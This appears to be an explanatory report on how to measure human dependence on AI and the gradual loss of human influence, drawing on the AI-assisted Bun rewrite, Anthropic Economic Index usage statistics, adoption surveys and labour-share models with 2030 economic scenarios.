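# Measuring human dependence on AI and the erosion of human influence

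## Why anyone would measure this, and what there is to measure

As people, firms and governments use AI for more of their work and decisions, they may come to rely on it and may also lose some of their say over the institutions they live under. Economists, AI companies and policy researchers have begun trying to measure both. They draw on usage records from AI products, statistics on wages and national income, and experiments in which people do a task without help.

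Much of the interest comes from the hypothesis that people could gradually lose influence over society as AI replaces them in its institutions, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It is contested, and there is no agreed instrument for testing it. Anyone who wants to build one must first decide what it should measure, because "relying on AI" covers several different things. A recent case from the software industry helps to separate them.

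### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had the AI system Claude translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun and employs Sumner.

Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once over 11 days, adding about a million lines of code. For every copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it. Sumner spent three hours beforehand working out the translation rules with Claude, then watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. He read much of the new code alongside the old. For the rest, he relied on the other copies' reviews and Bun's existing tests, which make over a million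 separate checks. He merged the code once every test passed. Users later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand.

*Delegation* means handing a task or a decision to an AI system. Here Sumner delegated nearly all of the writing and a very large share of the checking, but kept the decisions to start and to merge. Delegation is the easiest of these things to observe because the project's log records every change and the hour Claude made it.

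*Dependence* is how much a person or institution would lose, and for how long, if the AI became unavailable. The log doesn't measure this. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, because the translation was mechanical. *Bun's migration from Zig to Rust as a potential case study*, an essay posted before his account came out, is less confident. It notes that the team had already stopped typing code themselves and that the codebase had grown from about 600,000 lines to over a million. (Sumner later put the Rust at about 780,000 lines, so some of that growth may come from how the lines were counted.) Settling the question would require taking Claude away and measuring how long the team took to fix a serious bug.

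Something close to that happened by accident. On June 12, 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company responded by switching them off for everybody. Sumner had used a pre-release version of one of them, Fable 5. It was still unavailable when he met the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who recalls the meeting in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries, and a letter in which more than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. The letter is good evidence that customers minded losing the models, but judging how much they depended on them would require knowing how much work stopped, how many firms managed with an older model, and how long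 the others would have taken to recover.

*Human influence* is the degree to which what people want changes what happens, whoever does the work. Sumner seems to have gained influence in this sense. He wanted a safer code base and got one, and he says the team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand. Readers of the essay on Bun disagreed about how to describe this. One thought people had become more powerful because they could now reshape software on a scale they couldn't before. Another replied that all gradual disempowerment looks like empowerment from close up. A third saw the kind of fragility that mechanised farming brings, but thought people were still in charge of the aims.

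A short post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests a more practical test. It argues that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important, but people who rubber-stamp an AI's decisions may have. It also suggests trying mathematical definitions of power, but cautions that these may not be suitable goals to give an AI. If an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, that person is not very powerful. For Bun, then, the test is whether a human reviewer who disliked part of the code would notice it, object, and get it changed.

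Delegation, dependence and influence can change independently. Suppose a firm starts using AI to translate nine in ten of its documents, has its own translators do the rest by hand, and sends back any AI translation it dislikes. The firm delegates much more than before but is hardly more dependent. At another firm, AI use stays flat for three years while the two engineers who understood its systems retire. Its dependence has risen, but usage records would not show this. At a third, a manager who used to read forty AI-drafted decisions a day now approves them unread, with the same drafts and the same staff. Only influence has changed. A count of AI use therefore measures delegation, and anyone who presents it as a measure of dependence or influence needs to justify doing so.

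### Why influence might drain away

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Culture needs people to make it, enjoy it and pass it on, so a way of life that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them.

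AI that does these jobs better or more cheaply reduces the need for people. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI seeking power, because firms and ministries that replace people gain an edge over those that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they are also more likely to lose it in others. For example, companies that have grown rich on automation can use their money to shape laws and public opinion in its favour. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit sums up the argument: civilisation serves human ends mostly because humans are useful to it, so we should expect it to do so less once human thinking stops being useful.

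The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss in the economy, culture and the state. *Relative disempowerment* means that people's share of influence shrinks while their circumstances hold up or even improve. In the economy, they might live in growing comfort while AI systems make most of the choices about what to build and where to invest. *Absolute disempowerment* means that people end up worse off by their own standards, and may even struggle to secure basic needs because the economy puts the land and energy they depend on to other uses.

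An absolute loss of influence would show up in incomes, health and life satisfaction, but all three could rise during a relative loss. Formal rights are no better a guide, because people can keep formal authority that has no effect in practice. The British government still does many things in the name of a monarch who has no say in them, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar possibility for humanity as a whole. The analysis also distinguishes the influence people have at a given time from the chance that they lose it permanently. A society could have little influence and still be able to recover it. On this view, the loss would become existential if there were no longer any realistic way to reverse it.

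### The case against

For centuries, people have handed work to machines and decisions to courts, banks and civil services, and on the whole they have benefited, so why should handing them to AI be different?

Kulveit and colleagues accept the historical record but dispute what it proves, because all of it comes from a period when institutions needed human participation. Earlier machines took over some tasks, but workers moved to those the machines could not do, and employers and governments still needed them. If AI competes with people at nearly every task, including deciding, creating and keeping company, people will have nothing comparable to move to. The conference version of the paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, states that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation.

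The reply depends on its premise about AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped well before AI could replace most people, institutions would still need them, and the past would be a fair guide after all.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if wages vanish, income from AI still goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI is aligned (does what its makers and users intend), the handful of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have trustworthy AI advisers to warn them. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson thinks it quite possible that most people lose influence to a small elite, but puts the chance that everyone loses it, with alignment solved, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration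 of power or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might increase people's effective control, since it could get them what they want more reliably than they could themselves.

Kulveit's essay calls arguments of this type a shell game. When someone shows that people may lose economic power, the reply is that the state will redistribute. When the state looks doubtful, the reply is that culture or democracy will hold it to account, and when culture looks doubtful, the reply returns to the economy or the state. Each reply is reasonable alone, but all of these systems would be losing their need for people at the same time. This is a fair point against relying on a single safeguard. It is weaker against Davidson's question about the elite, who would still hold formal power and capital and have strong reasons to use them.

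A useful measure of human influence has to record whose influence it is, because an average could hold steady while influence passed from millions of people to a few hundred. Davidson's advice on timing also depends on measurement, more than he acknowledges. He suggests that work on the problem can wait because slow change will let people understand it as it unfolds and respond then. This advice is sound only if somebody notices the change while there is still time to respond.

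### What the paper proposes to count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each part of society that they discuss.

| Area | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make; the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised; how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people |
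| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI mostly produces; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are; changes in the way culture spreads |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and propaganda; how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They also want researchers to track how change in one area affects the others and to look for early-warning signs. Volunteers have started collecting figures of this sort on a public website, *Tracking AI Influence*.

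Most entries in the table measure delegation, meaning how much AI makes, decides or spends. The last entry under politics is about influence itself and is the vaguest. The table barely covers dependence, since none of the proposals involves finding out what would happen if the AI stopped. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, come closer to measuring it. They recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. They also recommend that governments track how many people remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter.

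A deeper problem, which Kulveit and colleagues concede, is that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve human interests. A thermometer maker can check a thermometer in melting ice, but nobody has an equivalent test for an economy or a culture. National output measures what sells, whether or not it does anyone good. Surveys record what people say they want, but culture has helped form those wants, so if AI produces much of the culture, reports of satisfaction are hard to interpret. One can still compare a society with its own past, or compare several imperfect measures with each other, but neither comparison gives a fixed reference point.

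### Indicators, and how they mislead

Nobody can observe influence directly, so every proposal in the table is an *indicator*, a number that one observes in place of something one cannot. Its *validity* is the degree to which it tracks what it is supposed to measure. The complexity of legislation, for example, is meant to indicate lost influence because when laws become too complicated for people to follow, control over them is thought to pass to the systems that can. But complexity could rise with no loss of influence, since laws also grow longer when the world they regulate becomes more complicated, and an AI system that explains a difficult statute well could leave voters better informed than before. Complexity could also stay flat during a large loss of influence, since a short, readable law might be one that no legislator seriously considered.

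An indicator's timing is separate from its validity. A *leading indicator* moves before the change of interest, as building permits move before construction does. A *lagging indicator* moves afterwards, as unemployment usually keeps rising for a while after a recovery begins. Some series first move in the wrong direction, which is worse than moving late. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart in which wages rise before they collapse. The reasoning is that while some tasks still require people, machines make those people more productive and their wages rise, until machines can do those tasks too. An official who watched only wages would see good news until late in the process. There is no past record to show whether a series leads or lags a change that has not yet happened.

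The first step is therefore to choose whether to measure delegation, dependence or influence, and whose. The next is to collect the data, which in practice often means persuading an AI company to share its records or running an experiment. The measure then needs testing, ideally on cases where the answer is known by other means. For example, a measure of dependence ought to give a high reading for a team that an outage brought to a halt and a low one for a team that carried on. The last step is to decide what level requires action and who has to act, preferably before the measure reaches that level. As Moon and Boudreaux observe, no single change in a gradual process looks catastrophic, so an official who decides afresh each year whether the latest figure is alarming will probably find it only a little higher than the one before.

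## Counting the work given to AI from usage records and surveys

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do, and counting tasks in those records is the most direct way to measure delegation. Anthropic has done this for Claude since February 2025 and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index, which is a *usage index*, a regular series on how people and firms use AI. Statistical agencies and pollsters instead ask firms and workers whether they use AI at all, and they get very different numbers.

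### From a conversation to a percentage

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), a report published in January, uses two random samples from one week of November 2025. The first contains a million conversations from individual plans on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The second contains a million records from the API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic treats API traffic as mostly business use. The API sample covers only customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so it leaves out firms that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, as the marketing trade site PPC Land points out.

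Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each sampled conversation, and researchers see the totals without reading the conversations. Claude first matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The most common match in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of chats and 10% of API records.

Claude makes this match whether or not the user is at work. By Anthropic's count, only 46% of the November chats were for work, while 35% were personal and 19% were for school or university courses. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the Americans who do it for a living, and the average for chat fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Anthropic's March 2026 report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), attributes the fall mainly to simple questions about things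 like sports results and the weather, and to coding moving out of chat. Simple personal questions can therefore lower the apparent value of the work people give to Claude.

The matches also yield a *task share* for each job, the fraction of its listed tasks that AI does or helps with. The March report found that in about 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This count is cumulative, so a job stays in it even if people later stop using Claude for those tasks. Anthropic's study of labour market impacts uses a stricter measure called *observed exposure*. A job scores higher if people use Claude for its tasks often and in work settings, if more of that use is automated, and if those tasks make up a larger part of the job.

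### What the labels capture

Claude then labels how the person and the AI divided the work. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user also hands over a task but then responds to the result, for example by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic counts both patterns as *automation*. It counts three others as *augmentation*, in which the person and the AI work together: revising a piece of work over several turns, asking for an explanation, and asking for comments on one's own work. A few per cent of chats fit none of the five patterns.

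These labels describe the form of the exchange, which only weakly indicates what the user gave up. "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automation, yet Anthropic notes that the request leaves Claude little to decide. Someone who spends an hour asking Claude to explain pensions and then buys the one it recommends would probably count as augmented. The translation request also gets the same label whether it comes from a professional translator in a hurry or a tourist who speaks no French.

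The January 2026 report added measures that fill some of these gaps. Claude rates how much freedom the user gave it to make decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. It estimates how long the task would take a person without AI, how long it took with AI, and how many years of education a reader would need to follow the request and the reply. It also judges whether the user could have done the task alone and whether the conversation succeeded. By these estimates, the average chat task in November took about 15 minutes with Claude and would have taken a person 3.1 hours without AI. Claude judged 67% of chats successful.

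The question of whether the user could have done the task alone comes closest to measuring dependence. The answer was no for about 12% of chats in both November 2025 and February 2026. But Claude has to guess the answer from the conversation, and an expert and a beginner can send much the same request.

Anthropic checked the new measures by having a researcher rate a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback, which staff had permission to read. For API traffic it used internal and synthetic examples. It revised or dropped the questions that Claude answered badly. For success, a simple question agreed with the human ratings better than a detailed one. Anthropic also compared some results with outside data and found, for instance, that Claude's estimates of education rise with the actual education of people in the matching occupations. It claims only that the measures are "directionally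 accurate", which is enough for comparing translation with building an app but not for interpreting small changes over time. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March report, lists a rise in average autonomy from 3.38 to 3.41 between November and February as statistically significant, but almost any difference is significant in samples of a million. A slight change in how Claude applies the scale would also produce a rise like this, and a check on a small set of transcripts couldn't detect it.

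API records need even more caution because each contains only one request and one reply. If a program sends fifty requests during a job, nothing in the data links them, and Claude labels each one separately. This hides much of the back-and-forth, so the records look like tasks that were handed over whole. Part of the gap between chat and API in the next table may therefore come from how Anthropic splits the traffic into records.

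### The series so far

| Sample | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | not yet measured |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | "decreased sharply" |

The first report, in February 2025, split chat use into 57% augmentation and 43% automation (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). Later reports give slightly lower numbers for the same period and leave a few per cent unclassified. Augmentation also led in a second report in March 2025. Automation led only in the August 2025 sample. The latest report, from June 2026, gives no overall split in its main text. It also combines chat with Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks, so any new figure would not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

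A share also doesn't measure how much people use AI. If people delegated ten times as many tasks to Claude in 2026 as in 2025, and also worked with it on ten times as many, every number in the table would stay the same.

### Why augmentation in chat fell and rose again

Nearly all of the early rise in automation came from directive conversations, which rose from 27% to 39% of chats between January and August 2025. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggest that better models needed fewer corrections, that users had learned to trust them with whole tasks, or that the users themselves may have changed. The rise appeared across many kinds of occupation, so a shift in the mix of tasks does not explain it.

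By November the directive share had fallen back to 32%. Anthropic thinks people may have worked more collaboratively because Claude could now create files, remember earlier conversations and follow saved workflow instructions. It concludes that the trend is still towards automation and that the August figure overstated its speed. That is a reasonable reading of four data points, but at least three other things were changing at the same time.

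Anthropic changed the model that labelled the chats, from Claude Sonnet 4 for the August sample to Sonnet 4.5 for November. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August chats with an older model, Sonnet 3.7, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Changing the labeller moved the figure by four points, as much as it fell from August to November. These effects are modest, as Anthropic says, but so are the changes between samples. Running the August chats through Sonnet 4.5 would show how much of the fall was real.

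The mix of users was also changing. In August, Appel and colleagues thought that people might delegate more as they gained experience. The February 2026 data suggest the opposite: 38.1% of chats were directive among people who had joined in the past six months, against 29.4% among longer-term users. The February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, which brought in many first-time users. If newcomers' share of chats rose from, say, 30% to 50%, the directive share would rise from 32% to about 34% without anyone changing their habits. That is more than the whole change in automation since November, which was one percentage point. The sample of longer-term users is biased, because it excludes people who tried Claude and gave up.

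Finally, some of the work moved to other products. Programmers who used to paste code into the chat window took up Claude Code, an agent that works on the files itself and whose traffic appears in the API sample. Suppose 50 of 100 chat tasks and 75 of 100 API tasks are automated, or 62.5% overall. If people keep doing the same things but move 25 of the automated chat tasks to the API, the automated share of chat drops from 50% to 33% (25 of 75), while the API's share rises from 75% to 80% (100 of 125). The total is still 62.5%, but anyone who looked only at chat would report that people had taken back a good deal of work from AI.

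The result depends on which tasks move and how they are counted afterwards.

| Case | Chat automated | API automated | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 25 automated tasks move | 33% | 80% | 62.5% |
| 25 augmented tasks move and become automated | 67% | 80% | 75% |
| 25 automated tasks move and each becomes four API records | 33% | 87.5% | 73% |

The third row best matches Anthropic's own description, in which coding is moving from augmented use in chat to more automated use in the API. That shift would raise automation in chat. The fourth row also matters because Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, so a job like the Bun rewrite would appear as many separate records even though one engineer started it. In that row, the total rises by more than ten points without anyone delegating more.

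Automation in the API fell sharply in February 2026, and none of these cases fits that fall. Anthropic reports that augmentation there rose only slightly, so most of the lost share must have gone to records that fit neither category. Perhaps the fragments of a Claude Code session don't resemble any of the five patterns. PPC Land also attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, though Anthropic's main text gives no reason. Either way, the fall is poor evidence that businesses have become more hands-on.

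Moving to another product can also change how people work. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork on the same kinds of output. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Across all conversations, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on the five-point autonomy scale, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Most of the gap remained when both products ran on the same model. So a programmer who switches to Claude Code probably delegates more. Neither the chat series nor the API series can show this change, because the programmer leaves one sample and enters the other.

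The usual way to correct for a changing mix is to hold it fixed, as statisticians do when they price the same basket of goods each year. Appel and colleagues did something similar to compare countries. They multiplied each task's share of a country's use by the worldwide automation rate for that task, then added up the results. This gave the automation share expected from the country's mix of tasks alone, which they could compare with the actual share. Countries that use Claude more per person automated less than their tasks would predict. The same method would work for comparing years if the mix included products and types of user, but it would also need the total traffic on each product. Anthropic samples a million records from chat and a million from the API regardless of their actual traffic, so nobody can combine the two shares from the samples alone.

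The timing of samples is easier to fix. Until 2026 each Anthropic report relied on a single week of chats. Coursework's share of chats fell from 19% to 12% between November and February, and fell much further in countries where students were on holiday than elsewhere. Anthropic now samples continuously. Its June report shows how much a badly chosen week could mislead, since tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

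### Asking users directly

Usage logs record what people type, but not who they are or what they think is happening to their work. In April 2026 Anthropic started a survey of Claude users. The June report links answers from about 9,700 respondents to up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June.

Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do more of their work in a year than it could already, and over a third thought it would then be able to do most or nearly all of it. People who automated more were more optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. Someone who is learning what Claude can do may well feel that they are learning while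 their own ability to do the task declines.

The main criticism of the survey is that its respondents do not represent the workforce, which Anthropic acknowledges. About 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, against 4% of American employees, and 23% are managers, against 7%. Only 12% are women. The "over a third" finding therefore describes a group with a great many male programmers. Weighting the answers to match the real mix of occupations would help with that, but not with the more basic problem that everyone in the sample uses Claude. Anthropic also removed people with fewer than five sessions in the period. The survey therefore leaves out people who have never used a chatbot and people who have given up on one.

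The survey is more useful as a check on the logs. Managers are 23% of respondents, but management tasks make up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for other things, such as writing and analysis. The task label on a conversation is therefore weak evidence of the user's job. Respondents also reported that AI could do more of their work than the logs for their occupation show it doing. Heavy users may be over-represented in the survey, or people may believe AI could do tasks they have never given it.

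Interviews can reveal workplace changes that a sample of conversations would miss. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. A firm that has redesigned its jobs around Claude, and stopped hiring the people who used to do them, has much more to lose if Claude is withdrawn. Measuring the effects on pay and on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, requires other statistics.

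### Why adoption figures differ

In 2025, 40% of American employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work, but that August only 9.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. Appel and colleagues cite both figures, each of which had at least doubled in about two years. Both are now too old to show current use, but the gap between them is still instructive.

The surveys' adoption figures probably differ mainly because one survey counts people and the other counts firms. If 400 people use AI at a firm with 910 employees, and nobody does at nine other firms with ten employees each, adoption is 10% of firms and 40% of workers. Most firms are small, so a count of firms mainly describes small businesses.

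Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A restaurant owner who drafts a job advert with a chatbot may reasonably answer no. The person filling in the form may also not know how staff use AI on their own accounts. But the question gives machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm can also answer yes without using a chatbot. Reported use also differs widely between sectors, which an average does not show. In August 2025 a quarter of firms in the information sector reported using AI, about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

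Anthropic's usage index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use for its size. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025. The index covers only Claude, so a country whose people prefer a rival product will score low however much they rely on AI. One heavy user can also outweigh hundreds of light ones. Utah had the second-highest score of any American state or district, but Appel and colleagues found signs that a noticeable part of its use came from coordinated abuse, with an unusually high directive share. They concluded after further checks that this did not drive their results.

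Comparing companies helps separate facts about AI use from facts about one company's customers. Anthropic found that people in poorer countries use Claude relatively more for coursework, while people in richer countries use it relatively more for personal matters. It notes that Microsoft's research found a similar pattern for school and leisure use. Because the two companies have different customers, the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one company's users. The automation share can't be checked this way unless another company adopts the same five labels or publishes enough detail to convert between the two sets of labels.

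None of these surveys asks the most useful question about dependence, which is how a business would cope if its AI tools were unavailable for a month. A firm that tried a chatbot once last week counts the same as one that could not send an invoice without it. Adding the question to an existing survey would cost little, and although the answers would be guesses, they would at least be about dependence.

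### Companies reporting on themselves

Only AI companies can see directly how people use their products, as Axios observed when the index began. They therefore decide which questions to ask, which weeks to sample and which numbers to put first. Business Data Solutions notes that Anthropic, which sells Claude, has a commercial interest in showing that AI helps people more than it replaces them.

The choice of headline number affects how much work appears to be automated. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported the January findings as a roughly even split with a slight edge to augmentation. That was true of chat, but in the same report about three quarters of API traffic, which includes most of the business use, was automated. The January report charted both series together, while the March report charted chat in its main text and put the API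 series in an appendix.

Some evidence also favours Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced that automation had overtaken augmentation in chat, an inconvenient result for the company. It discloses when it changes its labelling model, and it releases data by task so that others can analyse it themselves. But outsiders using that data still depend on the categories Anthropic chose, and they cannot tell what it decided not to measure.

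In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. In its account of the pilot, Anthropic says its contracts let it review the findings only for user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The groups were free to publish results Anthropic disliked. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

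The Stanford group's findings bear most directly on delegation. In over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction while Claude assisted. This is compatible with an automation share of over 40%, because someone who gives a precise order and takes the result is both setting the direction and automating. The Stanford measure is closer to influence because it concerns who decided what to do. The group also found that people usually adapted Claude's output before using it, although chat logs don't show what finally reached the client or the court.

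The pilot partly answers the objection about self-reporting. The largest gain is that outside groups chose the questions, but they never saw a raw conversation. Claude answered their questions for every conversation, and they received the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewording questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats that leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers when it did so. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study.

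Anthropic also selected the three groups, and it can decline to repeat the exercise, which it describes as slow and expensive. A national statistics office could not run a regular series on those terms. It would need access every year, the right to keep its questions the same when the company changes its products, and a sample of conversations that its own staff could read, with the users' consent, to check Claude's labels.

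## What wages, hiring and national accounts can show

Pay and hiring data indicate whether people's work is still needed more directly than AI usage records, which show only how much work people give to AI. An employer who can manage without workers has less reason to hire them or raise their pay. Statistical offices have also collected pay and hiring data for decades, independently of AI companies.

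### Why pay might track influence

The usual candidate for a measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economy as people producing things for other people. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Workers can influence the economy by striking, avoiding industries they dislike, and spending their pay on what they prefer. This influence weakens if employers can use AI instead and households have less to spend. Governments also need their citizens partly because they tax wages.

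But people can have a say without earning wages, by owning shares in the companies that profit from AI or by voting for governments that tax those profits and pay the money out. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though it expresses less certainty about the right answers in that case. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) points out that very fast growth could also bring in a lot of tax revenue to support displaced workers.

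A simple budget shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, it collects 24, three quarters of it from wages. Now suppose AI raises income to 133 while wages stay at 60. Revenue rises to 29, so the government has more to distribute, but only 62% of it comes from wages, so the government relies less on workers to raise it.

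If people lived on government transfers, their influence would depend on how they could respond to a cut. Workers can respond to a pay cut by withholding labour that their employer needs, whereas people living on transfers can only vote and protest. Because the labour share reflects only one kind of leverage, anyone using it as an indicator of influence should also track how much government revenue comes from wages and how widely people own capital.

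### What the labour share includes

Employee pay and benefits come to about half of US gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a different series, which also counts some of what self-employed people earn, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that the share has fallen ten points. Suppose an economy earns 100, of which employees get 50, the self-employed 10 and owners of capital 40. The labour share is 50% if only employee pay counts, 55% if half of self-employment income is included, and 60% if all of it is.

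Kulveit and colleagues call the share remarkably stable for over a century. The employee-pay series has been less stable, falling from the high fifties around 1970 to the low fifties by the mid-2010s, so most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Economists have blamed the earlier decline on weaker unions, offshoring and the market power of large firms, but still disagree about how much each contributed.

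Some changes in the labour share of national income have little to do with workers' bargaining power. The share often rises early in a recession because profits fall faster than pay. It falls when industries with few employees, such as oil production, do well, or when business owners take their income as profit instead of salary. An AI boom could lower it before AI replaces any workers. If pay is 50 out of a national income of 100, and chipmakers and data centre owners earn an extra 1 in profit, the share drops from 50% to 49.5%.

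### A model with 100 tasks

Even a perfectly measured labour share might not track how much work AI does. Suppose a product takes 100 tasks to make and sells for $100. People do 60 of the tasks, older machines do 40, and each task costs $1.

In the simplest model, firms always spend the same amount on each task. If AI takes over ten of the human tasks, people's share falls from 60% to 50%.

The result changes if tasks cannot replace one another, as extra wheels cannot replace a car's engine. Suppose AI takes over 50 of the 60 human tasks and does them for almost nothing. All workers move to the remaining ten tasks, so firms can produce up to six times as much if they can also get six times as many machines. Firms still need people for those ten tasks and compete to hire them, so wages rise until people receive nearly all the money that used to pay for 60 tasks.

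| Case | Tasks people do | Paid to people | Paid for AI | Paid for older machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Fixed spending, AI takes 10 tasks | 50 | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| No substitution, AI takes 50 and is nearly free | 10 | $59 | $1 | $40 |
| No substitution, nearly free AI, scarce machines | 10 | $29 | $1 | $70 |
| No substitution, one firm owns the AI and charges almost as much as human workers | 10 | $10 | $50 | $40 |

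The product sells for $100, so the number of dollars paid to people is also the labour share in per cent. That share is almost the same when people do 60 tasks as when they do ten alongside nearly free AI. If the older machines also became cheaper, the share would rise above 60%. If machines are scarce or there is only one AI supplier, it falls steeply even though people do the same ten tasks.

When AI is nearly free and machines are plentiful, people have bargaining power because production stops without them. But that power could end abruptly, with no warning to an official watching the labour share. If AI took over the remaining tasks one at a time, people would still receive about $59 when they had one task left, and nothing once AI could do that task too.

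### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model that lies between fixed spending and no substitution. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute. For small changes, its equation for the labour share is:

change in labour share ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ)(K/L)r

All changes are relative to an economy without AI and are close to percentages. AI affects a fraction m of tasks, and people use it on a fraction d of the occasions when those tasks come up. It automates a fraction ψ of that work, and each automated task leads to ρ new tasks for people. The expression −(1 − ρ)ψmd is therefore the work people lose.

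The middle expression is the spending that returns to human tasks because AI's tasks become cheaper by a. It depends on σ, which measures how easily tasks replace one another. Spending is fixed when σ is 1, and tasks cannot replace one another when it is 0. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. The last expression is the loss to workers when capital becomes scarce and its rental price rises by r. K and L are the initial shares of capital and labour.

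In the "substantial" scenario, m is 30%, d is 40% and a is 0.45, so AI performs 12% of the work. If it automated all of that work and created no new tasks, the lost work would lower the labour share by about 12%, or seven percentage points, and the shift in spending would offset a little under a quarter of that fall. More expensive capital would lower the labour share by about another 1.5%. The published effect is smaller because some AI use in this scenario helps workers instead of replacing them, and some new tasks appear.

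Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the GDP and labour share for each scenario. Multiplying them gives the amounts in the last two columns.

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP | Labour share | Workers receive | Owners of capital receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
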